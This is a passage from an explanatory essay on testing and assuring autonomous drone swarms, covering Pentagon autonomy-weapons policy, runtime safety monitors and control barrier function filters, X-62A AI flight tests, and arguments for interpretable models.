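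The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must also verify and test the system until there is "sufficient confidence" that it works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes an attack within the intended time and area. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must stop the attack or get input from the operator. Every weapon in the directive's scope also needs an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, regardless of its procurement route.

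The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no number of trials, so a program manager cannot use it to decide whether 299 trials without a failure are enough. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, which does not require the lowest possible risk. One of the department's under secretaries is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

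Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones from objects such as incoming missiles. A small gain in speed through turns could matter most in interception, so a learned controller's strongest military use may be exempt from the senior review, though not from the testing requirements. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

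The directive's provisions on software changes fit a finite-state machine well. After the first operational tests, developers must test each new or revised "operating state" as appropriate, and changes to the table of possible transitions between states may require new tests of the whole system. With a Chocolate controller, a reviewer can compare the old and new diagrams and see which boxes and arrows have changed. A neural network has operating states too, because the directive defines them loosely as any variable or set of variables reflecting the system's status. But the developers of a retrained network would struggle to show which of its states are new, so the cautious choice is to retest everything. An update can also require another senior review if it changes the algorithms enough that the original approval no longer covers them.

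The officials who approve a weapon for fielding must also verify that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive therefore requires both rapid changes and new evidence after each change. Developers can meet both requirements more easily if earlier evidence still applies after an update.

As of March 2026, the directive had last been revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, and no new version appears to have been published by early December.

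### The manual and the guidebook

In operational testing, military users try out a system under realistic conditions. The closest thing to a procedure for testing AI this way is the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). Testers must evaluate safety, security and interpretability (how far people can make sense of a model's decisions). They must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for. The manual sets no pass mark for either evaluation.

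The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning. The department focused on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because it was the most mature area, and plans to update the manual when procedures for other kinds of AI mature. The manual does not cover the racing networks that beat human champions or the networks that Zhou and colleagues flew on 16 drones. It would cover a network that learned to copy a planner's commands from recorded examples, although nobody could interpret that network either, because the exclusion depends on the training method, not opacity.

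The procedures are hard to transfer because they rely on fixed datasets. Testers must keep an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data, includes unfamiliar conditions and stays hidden from the developers. A network trained by reinforcement learning has no such list of inputs and correct answers. It generates its own experience by acting, and in a swarm its next readings also depend on what its neighbours do. The nearest equivalent would be a hidden set of scenarios, each flown or simulated with the whole swarm.

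Several other provisions would help anyone assessing an opaque controller. Contracts should give testers access to the model's trained parameters, training data and training methods. Test plans must account for the possibility that training again on the same data will produce a different model. Testers must characterise emergent behaviour and record failures. After fielding, they should support safeguards that alert operators, disengage the system or return it to an earlier version. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense), still included Manual 5000.101 in July 2026 and recorded no changes to it.

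The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more detailed, nonbinding advice, mainly for the government teams that test systems during development. It covers both machine learning and complex hand-written rules, and it identifies black-box components as a source of "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It also notes that removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designers, developers and testers.

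The guidebook treats opacity as a difficulty to manage. Its recommended methods include formal verification, assurance cases, separating critical code from the rest, and runtime assurance, in which a checked monitor overrides the controller in operation. It also recommends task-based certification, which accepts a system for particular tasks instead of for everything it might do. An authority might accept the search swarm for open country in daylight, with 15 to 20 drones and light winds, before anyone has tested it at night. Each task would still need the same number of trials, so at 299 clean searches each, four tasks would take 1,196. But the swarm could begin useful work after the first 299, and a change that affects only one task might not invalidate the evidence for the other three.

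### Whether any rule forbids opaque controllers

The directive comes closest to a prohibition where it requires systems to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Someone who favours inspectable controllers could argue that nobody can explain a decision made by a network with thousands of weights, so such networks should not be used in weapons.

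The wording does not support so strict a reading. The same sentence calls only for "appropriate" measures and ties them to the possible consequences of an unintended attack. The directive's principle of traceability refers to methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, which developers can supply for a network without interpreting its weights. Manual 5000.101 explicitly covers neural networks, and evaluating their interpretability would be pointless if only interpretable models were allowed. In 2023 Breaking Defense, a defence news site, quoted an official as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

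None of the three documents therefore forbids opaque controllers. They require evidence that is harder to supply for such controllers, and they let officials decide how much is enough. This fits R2 better if R2 means that opaque swarms are harder to assure, rather than impossible to assure. The developers of an opaque swarm need more trials after each update, have fewer arguments for reusing old ones and, if they used reinforcement learning, have no dedicated procedure for operational tests. The developers of a readable swarm can more easily supply evidence about each member, but they must also analyse emergent behaviour.

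The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president signed in June 2026, requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not mention explainable or interpretable systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action, so an opaque controller could meet that definition if someone can watch it and stop it. The new version of the directive must be consistent with the memorandum, so the directive's requirement for explainable technology may change.

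### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The biggest practical change is at the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent authority on whether weapons work before they reach troops. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reorganised it in May 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later found that staff cuts, limited workspace and organisational changes had weakened the testing office and affected its oversight of 173 weapon programs, according to Legis1, a legislative news service.

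The office also oversees few programs in the middle tier of acquisition, a procurement route that skips many of the usual steps to deliver weapons sooner. In fiscal 2024, it received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of these programs. By February 2026, it was overseeing 15 of about 110, according to GAO findings reported in June and covered in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The other programs must still test any autonomous weapons under the directive, but for most of them the independent office does not review the plans or the results.

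NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October GAO report that found some of the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not closely follow its own guidelines, as officials acknowledged. A written rule is therefore imperfect evidence that anyone has done the testing.

The June memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment but also requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". It set a 120-day deadline for standard methods, which officials must submit for review before any publication, and called for a plan that includes a dedicated AI test range. Standard methods could fill the gap that Manual 5000.101 leaves for reinforcement learning, but some versions may be classified, and outsiders could not judge whether those do. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment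 by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command and not with external regulators.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, complained in July that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and suggested using the pending update to tighten the definitions. *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the "kill chain", the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. For a swarm, that could mean reviewing the connected group as a whole, which is the level at which its hardest safety questions arise.

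Congress has been slower. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had backed new provisions on AI and autonomous weapons. The provisions do not yet bind the Pentagon because both houses still have to pass them and send them to the president.

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is meant to bring the services' scattered drone programs together under a four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating and 7 January as the deadline for nominating its commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. If it does not act, the defence secretary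 can delegate existing authorities, according to the memo.

The command's approved mission is to build affordable uncrewed systems rapidly and at scale. The memo and the opening date are about 210 working days apart. Ten searches a day on one range would allow 2,100 trials in that time, too few to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 even if the controller never changed. Testing on several ranges at once could provide enough trials, but not if weekly software updates kept changing the controller.

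### The case for speed and the case for waiting

Supporters of faster fielding can point out that test results go out of date. A swarm may have passed 2,995 searches against last year's jammers, but the enemy may have replaced them since. Delay also forces soldiers to do the job in other ways, and a rival may not wait. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January accordingly includes Swarm Forge, a competitive programme to discover, test and scale up new ways of fighting with AI. Repeated small trials like these can expose common faults early, and cheap drones make it affordable to crash a few.

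Better testing can also save time. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies so that weapons reach troops sooner. Automated tests, reusable simulations and early access to developers' data would shorten a programme without lowering the standard of evidence.

The opposing case starts with scale. If the forces fly 10,000 missions with a swarm that fails once in 1,000, they should expect ten failures. Every copy also runs the same software, so an enemy who finds one weakness can use it against the whole fleet. Learning from failures, as laboratories do, is much less acceptable when the failures happen among civilians. Human Rights Watch (2023) called even the current directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous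 weapons. Cutting the independent test office while expanding the programmes it should check weakens the safeguard that the case for speed depends on.

Much of the disagreement is about how bad a failure would be. In the simplest model, a swarm is worth fielding if the benefit of its successful missions outweighs the harm of its failed ones. After 50 clean trials, the failure rate could still be nearly 6%, so a cautious commander should field the swarm only if one failure does less than about 16 times as much harm as one success does good. After 299 clean trials, that limit rises to about 100 times. Fifty trials may well be enough for an unarmed swarm looking for a missing person, since the likely failure is a lost drone or a brief intrusion over the hospital, but 299 are probably too few for an armed swarm that might mistake an ambulance for a military vehicle.

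Learned controllers are not clearly faster to update once testing is included. Developers can retrain a network quickly, but they then have to start collecting evidence again. A modular controller may take longer to improve, but if reviewers can isolate the change, some of the old evidence still applies. This advantage grows the more often an enemy forces a change, at least for requirements that each drone can meet alone.

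### Civil aviation and AERoS

Civil aviation has long required reliability too high to verify by counting failures. For large airliners, regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that would take about three billion hours without such a failure, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to accumulate them. Manufacturers therefore rely heavily on evidence about design, including line-by-line tracing of software to its requirements.

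A neural network breaks that chain, because no requirement corresponds to a particular weight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning replaces part of the chain with a process it calls learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and measure how well the model handles new cases. They are also asked to make the system's outputs understandable to its users. The guidance does not ban neural networks, but it covers only systems that assist people or work as a team with them, and it leaves more advanced automation and reinforcement learning for later. Neither it nor the Pentagon's manual therefore offers a ready procedure for a swarm whose operator can only start it or call it off.

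AERoS, the assurance procedure used in the cloakroom example, is written for swarms. Abeywickrama, Wilson and colleagues adapted it from guidance that University of York researchers developed for machine-learned components. Its six stages are, in order, scope, safety requirements, data, design, verification and deployment, and developers return to earlier stages when the evidence is insufficient.

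The cloakroom robots ran simple, readable controllers, but AERoS borrows a process designed for learned components, because in both cases the behaviour that needs assurance is not written down anywhere. This matters for R3 because a regulator who accepted AERoS for a readable swarm would already have most of the framework needed to judge a learned one. However, AERoS organises the evidence without reducing the number of trials, and the cloakroom system is a case study that has not been certified.

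## Running a learned controller under a verified monitor

Runtime assurance is the main proposal for avoiding the choice between performance and assurability. Engineers keep the learned controller, however opaque, and add a small verified program that overrides it before a drone breaks a stated limit. If this works, developers can field networks that nobody can read, as stated in premise E3, and R2 is much weaker.

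### The Simplex design

The standard design, called Simplex, has four parts:

- The untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, flies the drone most of the time.
- The backup controller does one simple thing, such as braking to a hover.
- The monitor predicts where the untrusted controller's next command would lead.
- The switching rule determines which controller's command reaches the motors.

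Suppose that these parts run ten times a second on each of the search drones. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates the drone's position and speed after a tenth of a second of that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the drone within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the drone carries out the network's command. Otherwise it carries out the backup controller's command.

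*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in one line. Write *c* for the network's command, *b* for the backup command, *u* for the command the drone carries out, and S for the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the drone safe. Then

*u* = *c* if the predicted next state is in S, and *u* = *b* otherwise.

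S excludes some states in which nothing has yet gone wrong. For example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit it, but can no longer stop in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain why a monitor has to look ahead.

The drone starts in S, and every command that the rule allows keeps it there, regardless of how the network works. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup controller and the switching rule but, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, need not repeat that work when they change the network. The evidence that a monitored drone stays out of the hospital's airspace therefore remains valid after retraining, and readable controllers lose one of their main advantages, at least for limits of this kind. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the monitor should add to some existing confidence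 in the main controller, not replace it.

Fighter jets already carry such a system, in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. In May 2016, a student pilot fainted while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled it level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and aimed for the system to act only after an alert pilot would have pulled up. One pilot had said a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch it off.

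Engineers can calculate S in advance for a simple vehicle. For a complex one, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre in flight and check that it ends somewhere safe, although a long manoeuvre is harder to predict. A second neural network could propose the backup manoeuvres. The monitor would check each one and, if a proposal failed, keep the last one that passed.

Near a limit, Simplex can switch rapidly between its two controllers. This "chatter" wears out motors, so designers often keep the backup controller in control until the danger has clearly passed. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that Simplex also confines the network to the region that engineers can certify for the backup controller. They therefore gave a mobile robot several backup controllers and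 chose among them according to the situation. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and also when a network trained to imitate another controller was driving.

### A filter that corrects the command

A safety filter adjusts the network's command instead of replacing it. Engineers define a function h(*x*) of the drone's state *x*, which includes its position and speed. The function is zero or positive when the drone is safe, in the sense that it can still avoid breaking the limit, and negative when it is not. The filter then enforces

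dh/d*t* ≥ −αh(*x*),

where dh/d*t* is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that engineers choose. Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. At the limit, h is zero and may not fall at all. If some available command always satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

For most vehicles, the condition takes the form a·*u* + *b* ≥ 0, where a and *b* now stand for quantities that depend on the drone's state but not on its command *u*. Many times a second, a solver looks for the command that minimises

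‖*u* − *c*‖²

while meeting one such condition for each requirement and staying within what the motors can do. If the network's command *c* already meets them all, the drone carries it out unchanged. If *c* falls short of a single condition by an amount *s*, and the motors allow it, the solution is

*u* = *c* + (*s*/‖a‖²)a.

This is the smallest change that meets the condition.

### Two drones head-on

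Suppose two of the search drones fly straight at each other, each at 10 metres per second. In an emergency, each can brake at 5 metres per second squared, harder than the 2 assumed earlier for turning back from the hospital. Each needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so together they need 20. Leaving 2 metres between the stopped drones brings the total to 22. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the gap shrinks by another 4 metres first, and the total is 26 metres.

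A Simplex monitor would leave the networks alone until the gap had almost reached 26 metres and then command full braking. For a filter, let *d* be the gap and *v* the closing speed, and define

h = *d* − 2 − 0.2*v* − *v*²/20.

This is zero at a gap of 26 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second. Let *u* be the rate at which the closing speed changes, so that *u* is −10 when both drones brake fully. Then

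dh/d*t* = −*v* − (0.2 + *v*/10)*u*.

If α is 2 per second and *v* is 20 metres per second, the filter's condition becomes

*u* ≤ (2h − 20)/2.2.

| Gap at full closing speed | h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 36 m | 10 | Neither drone may speed up |
| 31 m | 5 | Each brakes at 2.3 m/s² |
| 26 m | 0 | Each brakes at 4.5 m/s² |

The filter starts to act 10 metres earlier than Simplex, but gently, and the drones would have slowed well before the last row. A larger α makes the filter act later and more sharply. The calculation assumes that the drones fly in a straight line, that both brake, and that neither speeds up during the delay.

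Such filters work on real drones. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes outdoor flights in which a related filter brought a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h to a stop before it crossed a virtual fence.

### From one pair to 190

Twenty drones form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. During most of the search the drones are about 450 metres apart, so no filter needs to intervene, but eight drones in the gap beside the hospital form 28 pairs at close range.

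The two drones in each pair have to share responsibility for avoiding a collision. If one drone of the head-on pair brakes when the gap reaches 26 metres but the other has a failed filter and flies on, they collide about 1.5 seconds later at 13 metres per second. A filter that assumed no help from the other drone would need 46 metres instead of 26, and its drone would end up flying backwards. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) studies how to divide this responsibility and whether the robots can meet all their conditions at once. Its formulation also allows for conditions that involve three or more robots.

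A filter needs its neighbours' positions. If a drone has heard nothing from a neighbour for three seconds, that neighbour may be up to 30 metres closer than it last reported, so a cautious filter has to keep 56 metres of separation instead of 26. When an enemy jams the radios, a swarm with cautious filters spreads out or stops, while drones with less cautious filters may collide. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a paper from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, lists unreliable links, limited onboard computing and fleet size among the main obstacles to monitoring drone fleets.

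Requirements that a drone can meet one at a time may be impossible to meet together. Suppose a drone is flying towards the hospital with another close behind it. It must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more to stay out of the zone, but at no more than 3 to avoid being hit from behind. No command meets both limits, so the solver finds no answer. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) notes the same difficulty for missiles flying together, where conditions that guarantee safety for each pair do not guarantee it for the group.

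The usual remedy is to let the solver violate conditions, with a penalty weight on each. The solver then minimises the weighted sum of the squared violations along with the change to the network's command. If the zone has nine times the weight of the separation, and both weights are large, the drone brakes at 3.9 metres per second squared. That is 0.1 less than the zone requires and 0.9 more than the separation from the drone behind allows. The weights express a sensible order of priority, but neither requirement is guaranteed any longer.

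*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) recovers a guarantee by proving an upper limit on the violation and enlarging the safety margin to absorb it. The paper also finds that part of the violation remains no matter how heavily the solver penalises it, because robots can brake only so hard.

Filters can also bring a swarm to a standstill. When the head-on drones have stopped 2 metres apart, both networks may still command "forward". The smallest correction along the line between them is to stay put, with no sideways movement, so the drones hover there until their batteries run low unless a gust or the networks themselves break the symmetry. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds a function that detects such a deadlock and triggers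 an escape. Rostomyan and colleagues prevent deadlock by making some robots yield more than others, and their simulated robots kept working when some of them failed.

Their proof that no deadlock occurs also requires the supervised controller to meet certain conditions. For a learned controller, engineers would have to show that the network meets them, which is the kind of work the filter was meant to make unnecessary. The separation of safety from performance that makes runtime assurance attractive therefore holds for avoiding collisions but not for completing the task.

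### Learned barrier functions

Writing a good h for a whole swarm is hard. Position and velocity take six numbers per drone, or 120 for the swarm. Singletary and colleagues note that exact methods for finding the safe states become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Designers can instead train a network to compute h. The training penalises positive values in states that lead to collisions, negative values in safe states, and values that break the rate condition. If each drone applies the same network to its nearest neighbours, the network need not grow with the swarm.

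A learned h makes the monitor opaque too. In the study of aircraft evading a pursuer, the guarantee did not carry over once a neural estimate replaced the exact safety condition. But a learned h may be easier to verify than a learned controller, because the rate condition concerns one state at a time and engineers would not have to follow the network through thousands of successive decisions. A valid barrier function also gives them the inductive invariant that is otherwise hard to find. They would still have to check every possible combination of neighbours' positions and speeds, and the flight would have to match the model.

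*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) concerns the more radical step of training the filter's behaviour into the controllers so that they can operate without a filter. This would save computing time and avoid conflicting corrections in flight. But it would also remove the small, separate program that a reviewer could check, so the original assurance problem would return.

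### What filters cost

The loss of performance depends on how close the task takes the drones to the filter's limits. In the search, a filter that acts when two drones are within 36 metres of each other would hardly ever intervene. But a racing drone could not fly through a gate 1.5 metres wide if its filter kept it 2 metres from every obstacle. The engineers would have to cut the margin to a few centimetres, and an error in the drone's position estimate could easily exceed that.

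The backup manoeuvre can also set the top speed. Suppose that a drone's camera detects obstacles at 10 metres, and that the drone has the same brakes, delay and margin as before. It can stop in time only if

*v*²/10 + 0.2*v* + 2 ≤ 10,

which limits it to 8 metres per second. A network skilled enough to swerve round the obstacle at 15 would gain nothing from that skill, because the monitor counts on a backup controller that only brakes. Engineers can raise the limit with a backup controller that swerves, but they then have to verify a more complicated program. Much of the performance that the filter costs comes from the simplicity that makes the backup controller easy to check.

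Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches to safe reinforcement learning: changing the objective so that the network takes fewer risks, and running a filter, often called a shield, during training. A network trained without a filter will meet corrections in flight that it never encountered in training. Training with a filter avoids this, but the network may have learned to fly at full speed towards every boundary because the filter always braked in time. Its performance may look excellent, but it would be more dangerous than the unfiltered network if the filter failed. Testers should therefore fly such a network in simulation with the filter switched off, to see how much of the safety comes from the network itself.

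A learned controller can keep its speed advantage under a safety shield. The shielded network that researchers compared with Ego-PlannerV2 still flew faster than that planner. But the network often failed among dense moving obstacles in simulation, so a shield does not guarantee safety in all conditions.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the system under test. It expects testers to explore riskier behaviour with less danger, and it lists five drawbacks:

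- The monitoring and response functions make the system more complex.
- Processing data in real time may take so much computing power that performance suffers.
- Defining a safety boundary in many dimensions, and checking it in real time, is a significant challenge.
- Observing a running program slows it down somewhat.
- The monitor itself needs verification and validation.

For a swarm, the third is the most serious, because each drone's boundary moves whenever a neighbour does. Small drones also have little spare computing power for the second and fourth. Engineers may accept the fifth more readily, since they can verify one monitor and use it with many versions of the network.

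### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to mimic other aircraft and fly under experimental software. In December 2022, AI agents flew it against simulated opponents in twelve test flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In September 2023, an AI agent flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an official account, reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, a jet covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. Safety pilots on board had an independent means of disengaging the AI but never had to use it during the dogfights.

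The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. An official credited the aircraft's safety trip system, which can take control away from experimental software, with letting engineers fly updated agents within hours. Under ordinary rules, each change might have required weeks of new checks. In *The AI Test Force*, Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Prince that people find learned algorithms hard to scrutinise. He said the X-62A lets very immature software perform badly without really endangering the aircraft or crew.

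These flights are good evidence that people can test a learned controller safely, which was their stated purpose according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). They are weak evidence of how often the AI would fail unsupervised, because the failure rate could still have been 13% even if all 21 flights had been clean and had used the same software. They also don't show whether learning makes a better fighter pilot, because officials refused to disclose how many dogfights the AI had won. In Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), Valpiani also said that no pathway existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a near-term path to certification, and the standards body ASTM has published a standard for using it on unmanned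 aircraft.

Singletary and colleagues tested a barrier-function filter on the same aircraft in September 2024, but over a human pilot. Their filter skips the optimisation and blends the pilot's command *c* with a backup command *b*, here a level 180-degree turn:

*u* = (1 − λ)*c* + λ*b*, with λ = e<sup>−βh</sup>.

The number β sets how late the filter takes over. When h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies. At the limit, where h is 0, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely.

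Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the pilot tried to break through an altitude floor, a ceiling and a virtual fence, and the filter prevented it every time. The jet did exceed its 4 g load limit by fractions of a g, because the filter's model of the aircraft's response was too simple. The model also ignored wind. Near the altitude limits, the jet bobbed as control passed between the pilot and the filter, and the filter began to act well before the aircraft reached the floor. Singletary and colleagues could reduce the bobbing by giving the pilot less control near a limit, but they chose not to. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that turns such filters into products, so independent tests would be valuable.

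*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a filter to a network trained by reinforcement learning, which flew a detailed simulation of the X-62A. Once tuned, the filter prevented violations of the aircraft's limits. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that AI agents on the real aircraft carried out 27 intercepts over eight flights in April 2026, using live infrared data. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes a parallel programme that tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by users, but gives no measure of how well the rules worked.

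AI agents now also fly standard F-16s fitted with a conversion kit, and the pilot can take over with a switch. When the Pentagon's research agency DARPA (2026) announced those flights, it said it planned to test several aircraft together. Valpiani, by then one of its programme managers, said that many hard questions remained about the trustworthiness of combat AI. All these aircraft carried a person who could intervene, whereas the 20 search drones would have only their monitors and an operator who can call off the whole search.

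### What a monitor cannot check

A filter can enforce a requirement only if engineers can write it as a condition on quantities that the drone measures or receives.

| Requirement on the search | Condition that a filter could enforce |
|---|---|
| Stay out of the hospital's airspace | Distance to the zone exceeds the stopping distance |
| Do not collide | Distance to each neighbour exceeds the pair's stopping distance |
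| Get home | Remaining charge exceeds the charge needed to return |
| Finish within ten minutes | None for a single drone, since the result depends on the whole swarm |
| Find the right vehicle | None, since it depends on what the camera image means |

The third row shows that filters can do more than prevent crashes. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters deal mainly with the vehicle's own safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its framework checks whether a high-level command would still let a car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. However, a car can meet all of these measurable conditions while heading to the wrong destination.

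Even when a condition can be measured, the filter depends on the accuracy of the measurement. If an enemy shifts a drone's satellite position by 100 metres, the filter will keep the drone away from where it calculates the hospital to be, and may steer it over the real one. The fallback can also be wrong for the location. Landing is sensible for a faulty drone over a field, but after a technical fault at a light show in Melbourne in 2023, as many as 440 of 500 drones attempted emergency landings in the Yarra River, and almost 350 were lost in the water, according to TII. The show was not strictly a swarm, but a swarm could fail in the same way if its members shared one fallback and one cause of failure.

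For an armed swarm, engineers could write the permitted area and duration of an attack into a filter, and the Pentagon's directive requires limits on both. They cannot write "attack only military vehicles" in the same way, because being military is not a physical quantity like distance or speed. They could have the filter use an image classifier, but it would then allow an attack on an ambulance whenever the classifier mistook it for a military vehicle. Evidence that a swarm picks the right targets still has to come from trials.

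## Whether performance requires opacity

Designers would need runtime monitors less if a controller that people can read performed as well as a neural network. Premise E1 implies that it doesn't, at least on some tasks. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the main proponent of the best-known argument against a trade-off between readability and performance. The argument comes from prediction, in which a model estimates something, such as whether a borrower will default, but takes no action.

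### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of past arrests, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. For example, American courts use COMPAS, commercial software that draws on more than 130 factors, to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. A rival model with three rules predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and false alarms.

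COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, though, because it is opaque only through its owner's secrecy. Rudin notes that people could probably interpret it if the company published it. A better example is Rudin's own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the simple models helped engineers find faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

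Many developers keep the black box and build a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that an explanation agreeing with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell when. Even where the outputs agree, the two models may rely on different information. The substitute model that Zhou and colleagues fitted to their drone network has this weakness, since it only partly matched the network's attention scores.

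Rudin considers a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. This is much weaker than requiring all controllers to be inspectable, because it would still permit a learned racing controller that beats every planner. A milder proposal would make organisations report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. For swarms, this would fill a gap in the evidence, because published tests of learned controllers rarely include a strong conventional one.

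### The Rashomon set

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, for the fact that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Write L(*f*) for the error of a model *f*, *f*\* for the best model in a class F, and ε for the extra error that the user will tolerate. The Rashomon set is then

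{*f* in F : L(*f*) ≤ L(*f*\*) + ε}.

Suppose that designers try many values for the distance at which the search drones move apart. The drones finish the search fastest at 31.7 metres, but any value from 27 to 36 adds at most a second, so the designers can choose 30. The same may hold for whole models, if the set of models that perform almost as well as the best is large enough to include a short list of rules as well as a complicated network.

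*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) looks for conditions under which someone could prove that a simple model exists before searching for one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the core of the argument:

1. Assume that every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ.
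2. Pack the Rashomon set with as many balls of radius δ as will fit without overlapping.
3. Each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls.

The argument does not apply if the set is too small to contain even one ball. The set is hard to measure for a large class of models, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that it is probably large if very different algorithms score about the same. In the e-puck experiments, evolved networks and state machines did score about the same in simulation, and the readable controllers then did better on the robots.

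### Noise and raw images

The theory depends on noise in the outcomes. Two people with identical criminal records may behave differently after release, so no model can be right about both, and a complex model's extra precision does not improve its predictions. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that very complex networks dominate vision and language, where the right answer hardly varies (an image of a chair always contains a chair), but argues that they have made no comparable difference to noisy problems.

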